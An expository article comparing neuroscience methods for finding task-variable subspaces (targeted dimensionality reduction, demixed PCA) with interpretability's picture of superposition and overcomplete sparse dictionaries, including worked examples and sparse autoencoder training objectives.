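# Task-variable subspaces and overcomplete sparse dictionaries as models of features

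## The two pictures and the equation they share

Each unit in a layer of an artificial neural network computes one number. Like single neurons in a brain area, single units often respond to several things at once, so researchers who want to know what the system represents usually describe the activity of the whole population. Neuroscientists tend to look for a few subspaces, one for each variable of the task that an animal performs. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain what happens inside trained networks, tend to look for more directions than there are units, with only a few active on any one input. Both descriptions use the same linear equation, with different assumptions about its parts.

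### Where the two pictures come from

The subspace picture draws heavily on recordings from the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in flexible, rule-dependent behaviour. In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) trained two macaques to watch a cloud of coloured moving dots and report either its motion or its colour, depending on a cue. They analysed 388 single neurons and 1,014 multi-unit signals, which pool the spikes of neighbouring cells. Many responses reflected a mixture of the animal's choice, the motion, the colour and the cue. Some units followed only one of these, but they lay on a continuum with the rest.

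Choice, motion, colour and cue are task variables, which are quantities that the experimenter varies or records and that have a value on every trial. A neuron that depends on several of them has mixed selectivity. The selectivity is linear if the effects of the variables add and nonlinear if they interact. However, the review *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* uses the term "mixed selectivity" only for the nonlinear kind, and traces it to *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* by Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013).

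The other picture came from research on artificial networks. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an Alignment Forum essay, recounts the history. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found that single neurons in vision networks seemed no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. The article series that includes *Zoom In* (2020) reported vision neurons that fired on unrelated concepts, and Geva and colleagues counted an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model. Interpretability researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated properties. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues explored the possibility that polysemanticity arises because the network represents more features than it has dimensions, which they named superposition.

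*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) lists mixed selectivity and polysemanticity as parallel concepts in the two fields. The parallel is close for a single neuron, but whether the neuron counts as mixed depends on which variables the experimenter chose, while whether it counts as polysemantic depends on which properties an observer considers unrelated.

### A response as a sum of directions

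The activity of m neurons at any moment is a list of m numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. This is called the activation space (neuroscientists also say "state space"). Kobak, Brendel and colleagues reanalyse recordings from 832 prefrontal neurons in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (2016), so each momentary response is a point in 832 dimensions, and the point moves along a curve during the trial. In a layer of an artificial network, each input likewise produces one point.

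A feature is a property of the input or the task whose value the population carries, such as the strength of the motion, the coming decision, or whether a text is in French. Suppose that the response shifts by the same vector whenever the value of a feature rises by one. That vector is the feature's direction. The linear model adds up the shifts due to all d features:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d = Wf

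Here h is the response, usually measured relative to its average, and f is the list of feature values. W is a table with m rows and d columns. Column j is the direction of feature j, and row i shows how strongly neuron i depends on each feature. All the combinations of a given set of directions form a subspace, such as a line for one direction or a plane for two that are not parallel.

Mante and colleagues regressed the firing rate of each unit on choice, motion, colour and context. The coefficients for all the units form a matrix W with four columns, one for each variable. Elhage and colleagues write a network layer's response as the same kind of sum, but their W has many more columns.

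The equation is linear only in the features. Elhage and colleagues think the features are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input, and they note that whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one considers the features to be. An analyst therefore has a lot of freedom in choosing them. If two task variables interact, their product can enter f as another feature with its own column in W. An analyst could even give every condition (every combination of values of the task variables) its own feature, equal to one in that condition and zero in all others. W would then be the table of average responses, and the equation would fit those averages perfectly without explaining anything. Any empirical content must therefore come from restrictions on f and W, and the two pictures restrict them differently in four ways.

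### Four settings

The model of Mante and colleagues has far fewer features than dimensions, with four columns for 1,402 recorded signals across the two animals. The design of such an experiment also limits how many dimensions an analysis can find. In the data of Kobak and colleagues, monkeys compared two vibrations, and the analysis distinguishes six frequencies of the first vibration and two decisions, which gives 12 conditions. At any one moment, the 12 average responses span at most 11 dimensions around their mean, however many neurons the electrodes record.

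In the interpretability picture, d is larger than m, so the directions form an overcomplete dictionary. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, call d/m its overcompleteness ratio. A space of m dimensions can hold at most m mutually orthogonal directions, so some of the d directions must overlap. If the directions have unit length, the squared inner products of all pairs, with each pair counted twice, add up to at least d(d − m)/m. For five directions in a plane, this minimum is 7.5. The overlap causes interference when one reads feature i by projecting the response onto its direction. The result is fᵢ plus a contribution from every other active feature, in proportion to how much the two directions overlap.

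How much this interference matters depends on the next setting, how often a feature has a value. Every trial of the dot experiment has a motion strength, a colour, a context and a choice. In the synthetic data of Elhage and colleagues, by contrast, each feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Features are sparse if only a few are nonzero on any one input, and features that are zero do not interfere.

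Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, two features in a single dimension. Each feature is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, independently of the other, and the response is h = f₁ − f₂. A nonlinear decoder estimates f₁ as the positive part of h and f₂ as the positive part of −h. It errs only when both features are on, because they then cancel. The share of each feature's variance that it explains is 1 − p/(1 − p), which is about 95% for p = 0.05 and zero for p = 0.5, the case of two variables that are each on in half of the trials. The best linear readout explains half of the variance at any p. One dimension can therefore represent two features well if they are rare and the decoder is nonlinear.

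Recovery can fail for larger sets too. If three directions lie in a plane at 120° to each other and all three features are equally active, the sum is zero, the same response as when none is active. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) likens this kind of confusion to aliasing, where different sets of values yield the same measurements. A definition of superposition should therefore mention recovery. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) require that the direction of every feature in the set overlap with that of at least one other, and that a single decoder recover all the values to within a stated tolerance. Two overlapping directions in a very large space can meet both conditions, so their definition is broader than that of Elhage and colleagues. In the sense that separates the two pictures, superposition requires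 more features than dimensions and overlapping directions from which the values can still be recovered. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the regime as having far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than patterns of active features.

The two pictures also differ in who names the features. In the dot experiment, the researchers know f on every trial and find W by regression. Anyone studying a trained language model usually knows neither f nor W. They must estimate both with an algorithm such as a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild activations from a few active members of an overcomplete dictionary, and then label the results. The equation alone does not determine a unique answer, since for any invertible matrix A, the directions WA with the values A⁻¹f produce exactly the same responses. Sparsity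 is the extra constraint used to select one solution. Shi and colleagues caution that a method can recover the values of features well without having identified the directions that generated them. Experimenters who name the variables in advance avoid this problem but miss any variable they did not list.

The last setting is the unit of description. A task variable may need several directions, for instance if the average responses to six vibration frequencies lie along a curve rather than a straight line. For each task variable, demixed principal component analysis (dPCA), the method of Kobak and colleagues, finds the few directions that best reconstruct the activity due to that variable. These directions form a block of columns in W. The unit of description is the subspace that the block spans, so rotating the columns within it does not change the description. *Sequential neuronal processing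 of number values, abstract decision, and action in the primate prefrontal cortex* reports that the activity carrying a "same or different" decision lay in a low-dimensional subspace that did not depend on which numbers the monkey had compared. In a sparse dictionary, each column is a separate unit, with its own value on each input and, ideally, its own label.

These settings usually occur together, but the equation doesn't require them to. An experimenter could name sparse features in advance, and an algorithm could search for unnamed subspaces.

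### Mixed neurons without superposition

Neurons can be mixed or polysemantic without superposition. An example with two neurons and two features, which Shi and colleagues also use, shows why.

Let the direction of feature 1 be (1, 0) and that of feature 2 be (0, 1). Neuron A then carries f₁ and nothing else, and neuron B carries f₂. Now rotate both directions by 45°, to (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2. The responses become

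A = (f₁ − f₂)/√2 and B = (f₁ + f₂)/√2.

Both neurons now depend on both features. If f₁ = 3 and f₂ = 1, for example, A is about 1.41 and B about 2.83, and neither value alone is enough to determine either feature. The two feature directions are still orthogonal, since their inner product is (−1 + 1)/2 = 0. Projecting the response onto them therefore recovers both features exactly on every input: (A + B)/√2 = f₁ and (B − A)/√2 = f₂. The two features fit in two dimensions without interfering, so they don't need to be sparse. A neuroscientist would call this linear mixed selectivity if the features were a stimulus and a decision, and an interpretability researcher would call the two units polysemantic if the features were "mentions a dog" and "is written in French".

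Any rotation that is not a multiple of 90° has this effect, so neurons are pure only when the features align with the neuron axes. Elhage and colleagues give one possible reason for such alignment. An activation function that acts on each neuron separately distinguishes the neuron axes from other directions, which may encourage features to line up with them. They see no reason to expect alignment in a word embedding, which has no such function.

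In the equation, mixing shows in the rows of W and superposition in its columns. A neuron is mixed if its row has more than one nonzero entry. Identifying superposition requires counting the columns, examining their inner products and checking that the feature values can be recovered. A population with more features than neurons must contain at least one mixed neuron, because m neurons that each responded to at most one feature could carry at most m features. But a mixed neuron does not imply that there are more features than neurons, and Shi and colleagues add that polysemantic units also arise in models with capacity to spare.

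Overlap between two directions is also weak evidence. In one of the two monkeys that Mante and colleagues studied, the regression coefficients for colour and choice were strongly correlated across units, so the two directions overlapped even though the population had room for many more than four orthogonal directions. The analysis then made the four axes orthogonal, so orthogonal axes in such a plot do not show that the brain keeps the variables orthogonal.

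Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, similarly divides the older idea that a population represents things jointly into "composition" and "superposition". He argues that the two differ in how they generalise and in what a linear readout can compute from them. A recording in which most neurons are mixed is compatible with either picture, so choosing between them requires other evidence.

### Three possible answers

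The two pictures might be rival hypotheses. If so, a given population carries either a modest number of variables in separate subspaces or a much larger number of sparse features on overlapping directions, and a good enough test on one set of responses would count against one of the two. That test has not yet been done for brains. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) lists as an open question whether sparse linear superposition describes real neural activity well.

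The two pictures might instead be one model in two regimes, with the regime depending on how rich the task is. A simple task may expose only a few of the many columns of W, so that the same brain would look different under richer stimuli. Or the system itself may adapt, learning a few separate axes when it has to handle a few variables that are always present. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues behave somewhat like this. They represent only the most important features, in orthogonal directions, when features are dense, and begin to overlap them when features are sparse. The natural test is to vary the task or the feature statistics and see whether the better description changes.

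Finally, the pictures might answer different questions. Someone who studies a decision wants to know where in the population the decision is encoded and how to read it out. Someone who audits a language model wants an inventory of what it represents, including things nobody thought to ask about. Shi and colleagues distinguish the underlying theories in a similar way, relating the proposed advantage of mixed selectivity to the number of dimensions that activity occupies across task conditions, and superposition to the number of features that one can recover at a fixed width. If the pictures do answer different questions, both can fit the same activations well and should differ only in what people can use them for.

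## Finding task-variable subspaces in a neural population

Mante and colleagues estimated W in the equation h = Wf by regression, as part of a method called targeted dimensionality reduction (TDR), which Kobak and colleagues set out step by step. The analyst regresses each neuron's firing rate on the task variables, separately at each moment of the trial. The coefficients of all the neurons for one variable at one moment form a vector in activation space. The analyst projects these vectors onto the leading principal components of the data to reduce noise, keeps the longest one for each variable, and makes the chosen vectors orthogonal, which gives one axis per variable. If the original vectors overlap a lot, the axes depend on the order of the variables, because each axis loses whatever it shares with the earlier ones.

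TDR assumes that firing rates change linearly with each variable and that one direction per variable is enough. Demixed principal component analysis (dPCA) makes neither assumption. It uses the average response in each condition, so it doesn't require a formula for how firing rates depend on a variable such as vibration frequency. It can also find several directions for the same variable.

### Splitting the average responses

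The analyst first averages each neuron's firing rate over all trials of each condition, at each time point. With N neurons, S stimuli, Q decisions and T time points, this gives a table X with N rows and S × Q × T columns.

The next step splits X into parts due to the different variables, with the same arithmetic as an analysis of variance. Suppose that there are two stimuli and two decisions, and ignore time for the moment. One neuron has these average rates, in spikes per second:

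| | Decision: left | Decision: right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus A | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Stimulus B | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 7 | 3 | 5 |

The overall mean is 5. The average for stimulus A is 3 above it and the average for stimulus B is 3 below, so the stimulus part is ±3. By the same reasoning, the decision part is ±2. Adding both parts to the mean gives 5 + 3 + 2 = 10 for stimulus A with a left decision, 5 + 3 − 2 = 6 for A with right, 4 for B with left, and 0 for B with right. These sums equal the measured rates, so there is no interaction.

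A second neuron has rates of 12, 4, 2 and 2 in the same four conditions. Its row and column averages are identical to those of the first neuron, so it has the same mean, stimulus part and decision part. These parts again add up to 10, 6, 4 and 0. Subtracting these sums from the measured rates leaves +2, −2, −2 and +2, which is the interaction. In the terms of the previous section, the first neuron has linear mixed selectivity and the second has nonlinear mixed selectivity.

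The parts are uncorrelated across conditions, so their variances add up. For the first neuron the total is 3² + 2² = 13, of which the stimulus accounts for 69%. For the second neuron it is 3² + 2² + 2² = 17, of which the stimulus accounts for 53%. Because the variances add up, dPCA can attribute a definite share of a population's variance to each variable. This requires every condition to count equally. Kobak and colleagues give a toy dataset in which two of the four conditions have 100 trials and the others have 10. Two signals that are uncorrelated in balanced data then have a correlation of 0.8. They correct this by giving each condition's average the same weight, regardless of how many trials went into it.

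In real data each of these numbers is a function of time. After subtracting each neuron's overall mean, one has

X = X_time + X_stimulus + X_decision + X_interaction.

X_time, the condition-independent part, is the average over all conditions at each time point. X_stimulus contains everything that depends on the stimulus alone, whether or not that dependence changes during the trial, and X_decision does the same for the decision. X_interaction is what remains. Each part is a table the same size as X.

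### Fitting a decoder and an encoder

Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) looks for a few directions from which one can rebuild X with the smallest squared error. It ignores the labels of the conditions, so its components usually mix time, stimulus and decision. dPCA changes the target. For each part it minimises

L = ‖X_part − F D X‖².

The decoder D has q rows, each of which is a set of weights over the neurons, so DX contains q numbers for each condition and time point. These are the demixed components. The encoder F has q columns and turns the q numbers back into a pattern over all N neurons. The input is the whole response X, but the fit only rewards rebuilding one part of it. Because the parts are uncorrelated, the loss separates into two terms:

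L = ‖X_part − F D X_part‖² + ‖F D (X − X_part)‖².

The first term is the variance of the part that the components do not capture, so minimising it compresses the data. The second term is what leaks into the components from the other variables, so minimising it demixes them.

PCA uses the same axes for reading and for rebuilding, but demixing often requires different ones, as an example with two neurons shows. Let s be the stimulus and d the decision, independent of each other and each with a variance of 1. Neuron A responds with s + d and neuron B with d. The stimulus therefore moves the population along (1, 0) and the decision moves it along (1, 1), at an angle of 45°. Projecting the response onto the stimulus direction (1, 0) gives s + d, which is mixed. Projecting it onto (1, −1) gives A − B = s, the stimulus alone. Rebuilding the stimulus part still requires (1, 0), because the stimulus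 does not affect neuron B. With D = (1, −1) for reading and F = (1, 0) for rebuilding, the error is zero. Using one axis for both leaves an error of at least 38% of the stimulus variance.

The encoder gives the direction in which a variable moves the population, which is a column of W. The decoder is the set of weights that isolates the variable from the others. They are the same only if the variables don't overlap. In noisy data, the best decoder is a compromise between isolating the variable and limiting noise, since A − B combines the noise of both neurons.

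Reduced-rank regression solves the minimisation exactly. The analyst first regresses X_part on X with no limit on the number of components, which gives the N × N matrix M = X_part Xᵀ(X Xᵀ)⁻¹. The analyst then applies PCA to the predictions MX and puts the q leading directions into the columns of a matrix U. The encoder is F = U and the decoder is D = UᵀM. This works because the first regression already has the smallest error of any linear function of X, and PCA then gives the best approximation of MX with q components. The analyst repeats this for each part. A penalty on large weights guards against overfitting, although it made almost no difference in the data that Kobak and colleagues analysed. In the published reviews of their paper, one referee thought the idea "rather simple" once it was clear that an existing algorithm solved it, and Kobak and colleagues replied that this was a strength.

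Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), an older method, also finds directions that separate conditions. It chooses them to classify individual responses, whereas dPCA chooses them to reconstruct the average response of each class. If two of three stimuli evoke similar responses, LDA may space all three evenly, while dPCA keeps the similar ones close together.

The columns of F are orthogonal within one variable, as in PCA. Nothing in the loss links the encoders of different variables, so the stimulus and decision axes can be at any angle to each other. The 2011 version of dPCA required orthogonality, and when Kobak and colleagues ran it on the same data, it demixed less well and missed some weak components completely. But demixing fails if the main directions of two variables coincide, because no linear decoder can then tell them apart.

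### The vibration data

The main example is the vibration task from the previous section, with its 12 conditions and 832 prefrontal neurons. Each of two monkeys felt a vibration on its fingertip at a frequency between 10 and 34 Hz, waited three seconds, felt a second vibration, and pressed one of two buttons to report which had the higher frequency. The neurons come from many separate sessions, so the population is a composite, and no one observed its joint state on a single trial.

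Kobak and colleagues report that two TDR components, one for the stimulus and one for the decision, explain 22% of the variance of the average firing rates, while the first six principal components explain 69%. A referee called this comparison uncharitable to Mante and colleagues, who had estimated a term for activity common to all conditions but chose not to build an axis from it. The objection is fair, because the comparison counts variance from this common activity, which TDR was never meant to capture. It also compares two components with six.

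That kind of activity dominates. In an earlier version of the analysis, *Demixed principal component analysis of population activity in higher cortical areas*, Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2014) put the condition-independent share at about 90% of the signal variance in the vibration data. Signal variance is the variance left after subtracting an estimate of the remaining noise. The stimulus, the decision and their interaction share the other 10% or so, and the stimulus and decision shares are closer to equal than in a spatial memory task from the same paper. In the published version, the condition-independent share ranges from 65% to 90% across four datasets from monkeys and rats. Since all the task-dependent activity together accounts for only about a tenth of the signal variance in the vibration data, a good part of the 22% that the TDR components explain is probably condition-independent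 activity that leaks into the two readouts.

dPCA captures almost as much variance as PCA does with the same number of components, so demixing costs little here. To measure how pure a component is, Kobak and colleagues take the largest fraction of its variance that comes from any one of the four parts. This index would be 1 for a perfectly demixed component and 0.25 for one that draws equally on all four. The average is 0.55 for single neurons, 0.76 for the first 15 principal components and 0.98 for the first 15 components of dPCA. The neurons are mixed, but a linear readout can separate what they carry almost completely.

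The neurons' weights on each component form a single hump centred on zero, and a clustering algorithm found only one cluster of neurons in each dataset. There is no separate group of stimulus neurons or decision neurons. *The geometry of cognition* (Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool, 2026) reviews similar results from touch-related and premotor areas, where separable readouts exist even though single-neuron responses form a continuum.

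Most of the encoding axes for different variables are close to orthogonal. Across the four datasets, 38 of 277 pairs (14%) deviate significantly from a right angle. Bayones and colleagues point out that dPCA, unlike PCA, does not impose orthogonality, and they take the near-orthogonality as evidence that the population keeps different signals functionally separate. However, random directions in a high-dimensional space are also nearly orthogonal. In N dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two of them has a standard deviation of 1/√N, which is about 0.035 for 832 neurons. By Kobak and colleagues' criterion, two axes in the vibration data count as overlapping only if the angle between them is less than about 83°. Near-orthogonality therefore shows that the readouts interfere little with each other, but neurons with independent random weights would produce the same result. The overlapping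 pairs are more informative, since chance would produce fewer than one among 277. In these pairs, neurons that express one component also tend to express the other.

A single variable can occupy several directions. The direction that carries the first frequency rotates during the delay, so its subspace during the second vibration differs from that during the first, though the two are far from orthogonal. But a count of components can overstate the number of directions. The second and third decision components look like the first and second time derivatives of the leading one, and Kobak and colleagues suspect an artefact. Suppose that every neuron carries the same signal z(t) with its own weight aᵢ, but with a small shift in timing τᵢ because the neurons come from different sessions. The response of neuron i is then

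aᵢ z(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢ z(t) + aᵢτᵢ z′(t).

The second term has a different pattern of weights across neurons, so the analysis returns a second component even though there is only one signal in one direction.

### What the labels and the averages leave out

How dPCA labels a component depends on which variables the analyst chooses. In the spatial memory task, a square appeared at one location, and after a delay a second square appeared either at the same location or at the opposite one. Monkeys reported whether the two matched. With "first location" and "match" as the variables, dPCA found strong interaction components. Kobak and colleagues explain that these are stimulus components, because the first location and the match variable together determine the second location. If one codes two opposite locations as +1 and −1, and match and non-match likewise, the second location is the product of the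 other two variables. If the analyst had chosen the two locations as the variables, the second location would have appeared as a main effect and the match signal as an interaction. Similarly, rats in two odour tasks received a reward only for certain combinations of odour and choice, so neurons tuned to reward appear under "interaction".

Variables that the experiment never varied have no component. A property that stays constant adds the same vector to every response and disappears when the analyst subtracts the mean. An unrecorded property that varies from trial to trial mostly averages out. One that follows the same time course on every trial ends up in the condition-independent part. Breathing, pupil size and body movements may do this, and Kobak and colleagues speculate that such variables explain some of the large condition-independent share. But the share is not always large. *Distractibility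 and impulsivity neural states are distinct from selective attention* reports a dPCA in which a measure of attention accounted for 53% of the explained variance, the upcoming detection of a target for 19%, their interaction for 23%, and everything else for 5%. These percentages depend on the experiment, so they can't be treated as fixed properties of the brain area.

Variables that always change together cannot be separated. The analysis of the vibration data used only correct trials (the monkeys made errors on about 6%), so the decision always matched which vibration had the higher frequency. If two features have the same value f on every trial, their joint contribution to the response is f(w₁ + w₂), and the data determine only the sum of the two directions. The "decision" component could therefore reflect the comparison of the vibrations, the choice, the planned button press or any combination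 of these. Including error trials helps, and the odour datasets do include them, but their decision signals may still reflect the direction in which the rat was moving.

The number of conditions limits the dimension of each part. At any one moment, 12 average responses can span at most 11 dimensions around their mean: five for the stimulus, one for the decision and five for the interaction. The part for a binary decision therefore has at most one dimension at a given moment, whatever the brain is doing, and any further decision components must come from changes over time.

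dPCA scales badly as more variables are named and varied, because it requires data from every combination of their values. Ten binary variables would require 1,024 conditions, with more than a thousand main effects and interactions. The variables must also be discrete. In one of the odour tasks, the rats made essentially no errors with pure odours, so Kobak and colleagues had to leave those conditions out of the fit. They also found that demixing needed at least about 100 neurons even for time, stimulus and decision. Newer methods relax some of these requirements. Bayones and colleagues describe model-based versions of TDR, which fit low-dimensional patterns directly as functions of named variables and can handle continuous variables and single trials. They also describe sparse component analysis, which needs no labels. It looks for factors active only during short stretches of time, but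 still requires them to occupy orthogonal dimensions, so it can never return more factors than neurons.

### Activity outside the coding dimensions

Another problem is that the directions from which an analyst can best read a variable may not be those that determine the animal's behaviour. Pereira-Obilinovic, Daie and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Neural dynamics outside task-coding dimensions drive decision trajectories through transient amplification*, using recordings from mice. Each mouse heard a high or low tone, waited 1.2 seconds, and then licked left or right. The data cover 28 mice, 176 sessions and 7,884 neurons from the anterior lateral motor cortex, which the mouse needs to maintain its choice during the delay.

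They used LDA to find three coding dimensions that separate left from right trials: the sample dimension during the tone, the choice dimension late in the delay, and the response dimension just after the go signal. Together the three explain about 20% of the variance. "Residual" dimensions are directions orthogonal to all three.

They then trained a recurrent network, in which each unit stood for one recorded neuron, to reproduce the average activity on correct trials. The units could influence each other only through a small number P of population dimensions. With three dimensions, the network explained almost 90% of the variance, but these dimensions were about 80° away from the coding dimensions in the data. Using 12 dimensions raised the explained variance only to 97% but greatly improved the alignment. Most of the analysis uses a network with three coding and seven residual dimensions.

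To test which dimensions mattered, Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues gave the network 100-millisecond input pulses during the delay. A pulse along the choice dimension pushed the activity off its normal course, but the activity soon returned, and the final choice rarely changed. The choice dimension became more sensitive only late in the delay. Pulses along a few of the residual dimensions often flipped the choice, even though each accounted for only 1–4% of the variance. Similarly, perturbing the 20–30 units most aligned with an influential residual dimension abolished the difference between left and right trials. The firing rates of these units differed by only 0.3 spikes per second between left and right trials. Perturbing the most choice-selective units, whose rates differed by 15 spikes per second, had only a passing effect.

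The proposed mechanism is one-way amplification. In a much simplified linear version, let c be the activity along the choice dimension and r the activity along a residual dimension, with

dc/dt = −c + kr and dr/dt = −r.

Both r and c decay if left alone, and r drives c but c doesn't drive r. A pulse of size 1 in c fades. A pulse of size 1 in r produces c = k t e⁻ᵗ, which peaks at k/e (about 3.7 for k = 10) before it fades. The fitted network is nonlinear and has two stable end states, one for each choice. If the temporary swing carries the activity far enough towards the other state, the network settles there and the choice flips.

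They also fitted a network to one session with 102 simultaneously recorded neurons, using an input that was constant within each trial but varied across trials to account for differences between them. Inputs restricted to the coding dimensions did not produce consistent errors. Errors became consistent as the share of the input along residual dimensions increased, with the input's total size held fixed.

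All of these perturbations were made in the fitted networks, not in mice. They show that a network consistent with the recordings can make decisions in this way, but not that the mouse brain does. The results did hold across several random starting points and numbers of dimensions, and in both hemispheres. Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues also cite experiments with targeted stimulation of neurons in the same area that had consistent results. The control using random pulses orthogonal to all of the network's dimensions deserves less weight. These pulses had no effect, but the network's design almost guarantees this, because units influence each other only through those dimensions. Pulses of equal size are also not equally natural, because a pulse along a direction with 1–4% of the variance takes the activity further outside its usual range than one along a direction with more variance.

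dPCA could still find some of the influential residual dimensions, even though they lie outside the coding dimensions. Some resemble a steady ramp during the delay or the mean activity over both kinds of trial, and dPCA would place at least the mean activity in the condition-independent part. Others resemble no known task signal and carry little variance, so an analyst who kept only the leading components for each variable could easily discard them.

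## Finding a sparse dictionary with more features than dimensions

TDR and dPCA require the experimenter to name the variables and know their values on every trial. Without those values, the analyst has to infer them from the response h. This is easy if the feature directions are known and linearly independent, because h = Wf then has only one solution for f. But d directions in m dimensions can't all be linearly independent if d is larger than m. At least d − m independent changes to the feature values then leave h unchanged, so infinitely many sets of feature values fit the same response.

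### Three directions in a plane

The smallest example with nontrivial geometry has three unit vectors in a plane, 120° apart: w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−½, √3/2) and w₃ = (−½, −√3/2). They sum to zero, so adding the same number t to all three feature values leaves the response unchanged.

Suppose only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1. The response is h = w₁, and the possible solutions are (1 + t, t, t) for any t. Least squares gives the solution with the smallest sum of squares, which has t = −⅓. That solution is (0.67, −0.33, −0.33), in which all three features are active. Minimising the sum of absolute values (the L1 norm) gives t = 0 and the correct answer, (1, 0, 0).

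If features 1 and 2 are both active, h = w₁ + w₂, which is the same point as −w₃. The solution with the smallest L1 norm is then (0, 0, −1), which wrongly represents h as feature 3 with a negative value. If we know that feature values are never negative, we can rule this solution out, and (1, 1, 0) has the smallest L1 norm of those that remain.

| True values | Least squares | Smallest L1 norm, any sign | Smallest L1 norm, no negative values |
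|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (0.67, −0.33, −0.33) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.33, 0.33, −0.67) | (0, 0, −1) | (1, 1, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

In the last row, the response is the same as when no feature is active, so no method can recover the active features. Recovery can also fail when the values are unequal. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* uses the same three directions for red, green and blue, so a dark red with values (⅓, 0, 0) and a salmon with values (1, ⅔, ⅔) map to the same point. The nonnegative solution is dark red for both, since it always subtracts the smallest of the three values from all of them.

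Variables that are always on, such as motion strength and colour in the dot task, therefore generally can't share dimensions in this way. Shi and colleagues show that if the features are uncorrelated and have equal variances, even the best linear readout loses a fraction (d − m)/d of the variance, which is a third in this example. Exceptions include variables that constrain each other so that together they vary along only m dimensions, and variables that take a few discrete values that happen to map to different points.

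### How many dimensions recovery requires

For larger dictionaries, a solution with at most k nonzero values is the only one that sparse if every set of 2k directions is linearly independent, which requires at least 2k dimensions. If two different lists with at most k nonzero values produced the same response, their difference would have at most 2k nonzero values and produce a response of zero, which linear independence rules out. The three directions in the plane fail this test for k = 2, so the solution in the second row of the table is unique only because negative values are not allowed.

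Knowing that the sparse solution is unique doesn't provide a practical way to find it. There are more than 10⁵¹ ways to choose 20 active features out of 3,200, far too many to try one by one. Minimising the L1 norm of f subject to Wf = h avoids this search, because it is a convex problem that a computer can solve efficiently. According to a result by Candès and colleagues (2006), which Shi and colleagues review, this method finds the correct f if W nearly preserves the length of every sparse vector. Random directions have this property with high probability once m reaches the order of k log(d/k).

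Simpler readouts require a larger width m or have weaker guarantees. The table gives the order of m that suffices in each case, omitting constants.

| Readout | What it recovers | For which inputs | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse optimisation | All values exactly | Every input with at most k active features | k log(d/k) |
| One fixed linear map | Each value to within ε | Every input with at most k active features and values between −1 and 1 | k² log(d) / ε² |
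| One linear map, a bias and a ReLU | Which on/off features are on | Almost all random inputs with k active features on average | k log(d) |

The second row comes from Garg and colleagues (2026), again as Shi and colleagues report it. Garg and colleagues also proved that no linear map can do much better in the worst case when k is at most on the order of log(d). With 10 active features out of a million, k log(d/k) is about 115 and k² log(d) is about 1,400. Both formulas omit constants, so only their growth is meaningful. Doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the first and quadruples the second.

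The last row is from *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*. A ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result assumes that the directions are evenly spread and overlap little. If the readout has to work for every input, not just almost every input, the width for random directions rises to about k² log(d), the same as for the linear map.

All three rows take W as given. For a trained network, nobody knows W.

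### Sparse coding and sparse autoencoders

Neuroscientists learned W from data long before anyone applied the idea to language models. *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction* (Beyeler, Rounds and colleagues, 2019) describes how Olshausen and Field modelled patches of natural images as weighted sums of basis images. They fitted both the basis images and the weights, keeping most weights near zero for any one patch. The resulting basis images resembled the receptive fields of simple cells in the primary visual cortex, which respond to edges at a particular place and angle. The best match required an overcomplete set, with more basis images than the effective number of dimensions in the input.

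However, each weight in sparse coding is the activity of one neuron, and the neurons outnumber the dimensions of the image. Beyeler and colleagues point out that about 1 million fibres of the optic nerve feed more than 100 million neurons in the primary visual cortex. In superposition, by contrast, the features outnumber the neurons. The mathematics is the same, but a brain area that does sparse coding in Olshausen and Field's sense could have one neuron for every feature and no superposition.

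Hoyer later required both the weights and the inputs to be nonnegative, because neurons can't fire at negative rates and because signed components can cancel each other. The ban on negative values in the three-direction example also prevents this cancellation.

Sparse coding of network activations uses the same objective. In the version that Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, analyses, one looks for a dictionary W, an offset c and a nonnegative list of values z for every response h that together minimise the average of

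‖h − Wz − c‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the L1 norm of z, weighted by λ. Every column of W must have length 1. Otherwise, lengthening the columns and shrinking z to match could make the penalty arbitrarily small without changing the reconstruction.

Solving for z separately on each input is slow. A sparse autoencoder replaces this step with a trained encoder that needs a single pass:

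z = ReLU(Vh + b) and ĥ = Wz + c.

Each latent is a unit of the autoencoder with its own row of the encoder matrix V, its own direction (a column of W) and its own activation zⱼ on each input. Training adjusts V, W, b and c by gradient descent on the loss above, with ĥ as the reconstruction. dPCA uses the names "encoder" and "decoder" the other way round.

The L1 penalty makes the autoencoder underestimate feature values. If a feature with the value a is the only one active and the dictionary contains its exact direction, the loss is (a − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = a − λ/2. The autoencoder therefore underestimates every value by λ/2 and misses features with values below λ/2. TopK has no penalty, so it doesn't shrink the values. It keeps the k largest entries of Vh + b and sets the others to zero, which allows the same number of latents for a simple input as for a complicated one. BatchTopK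 lets this number vary between inputs by choosing the largest entries across a whole batch. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and leaves values above it unchanged.

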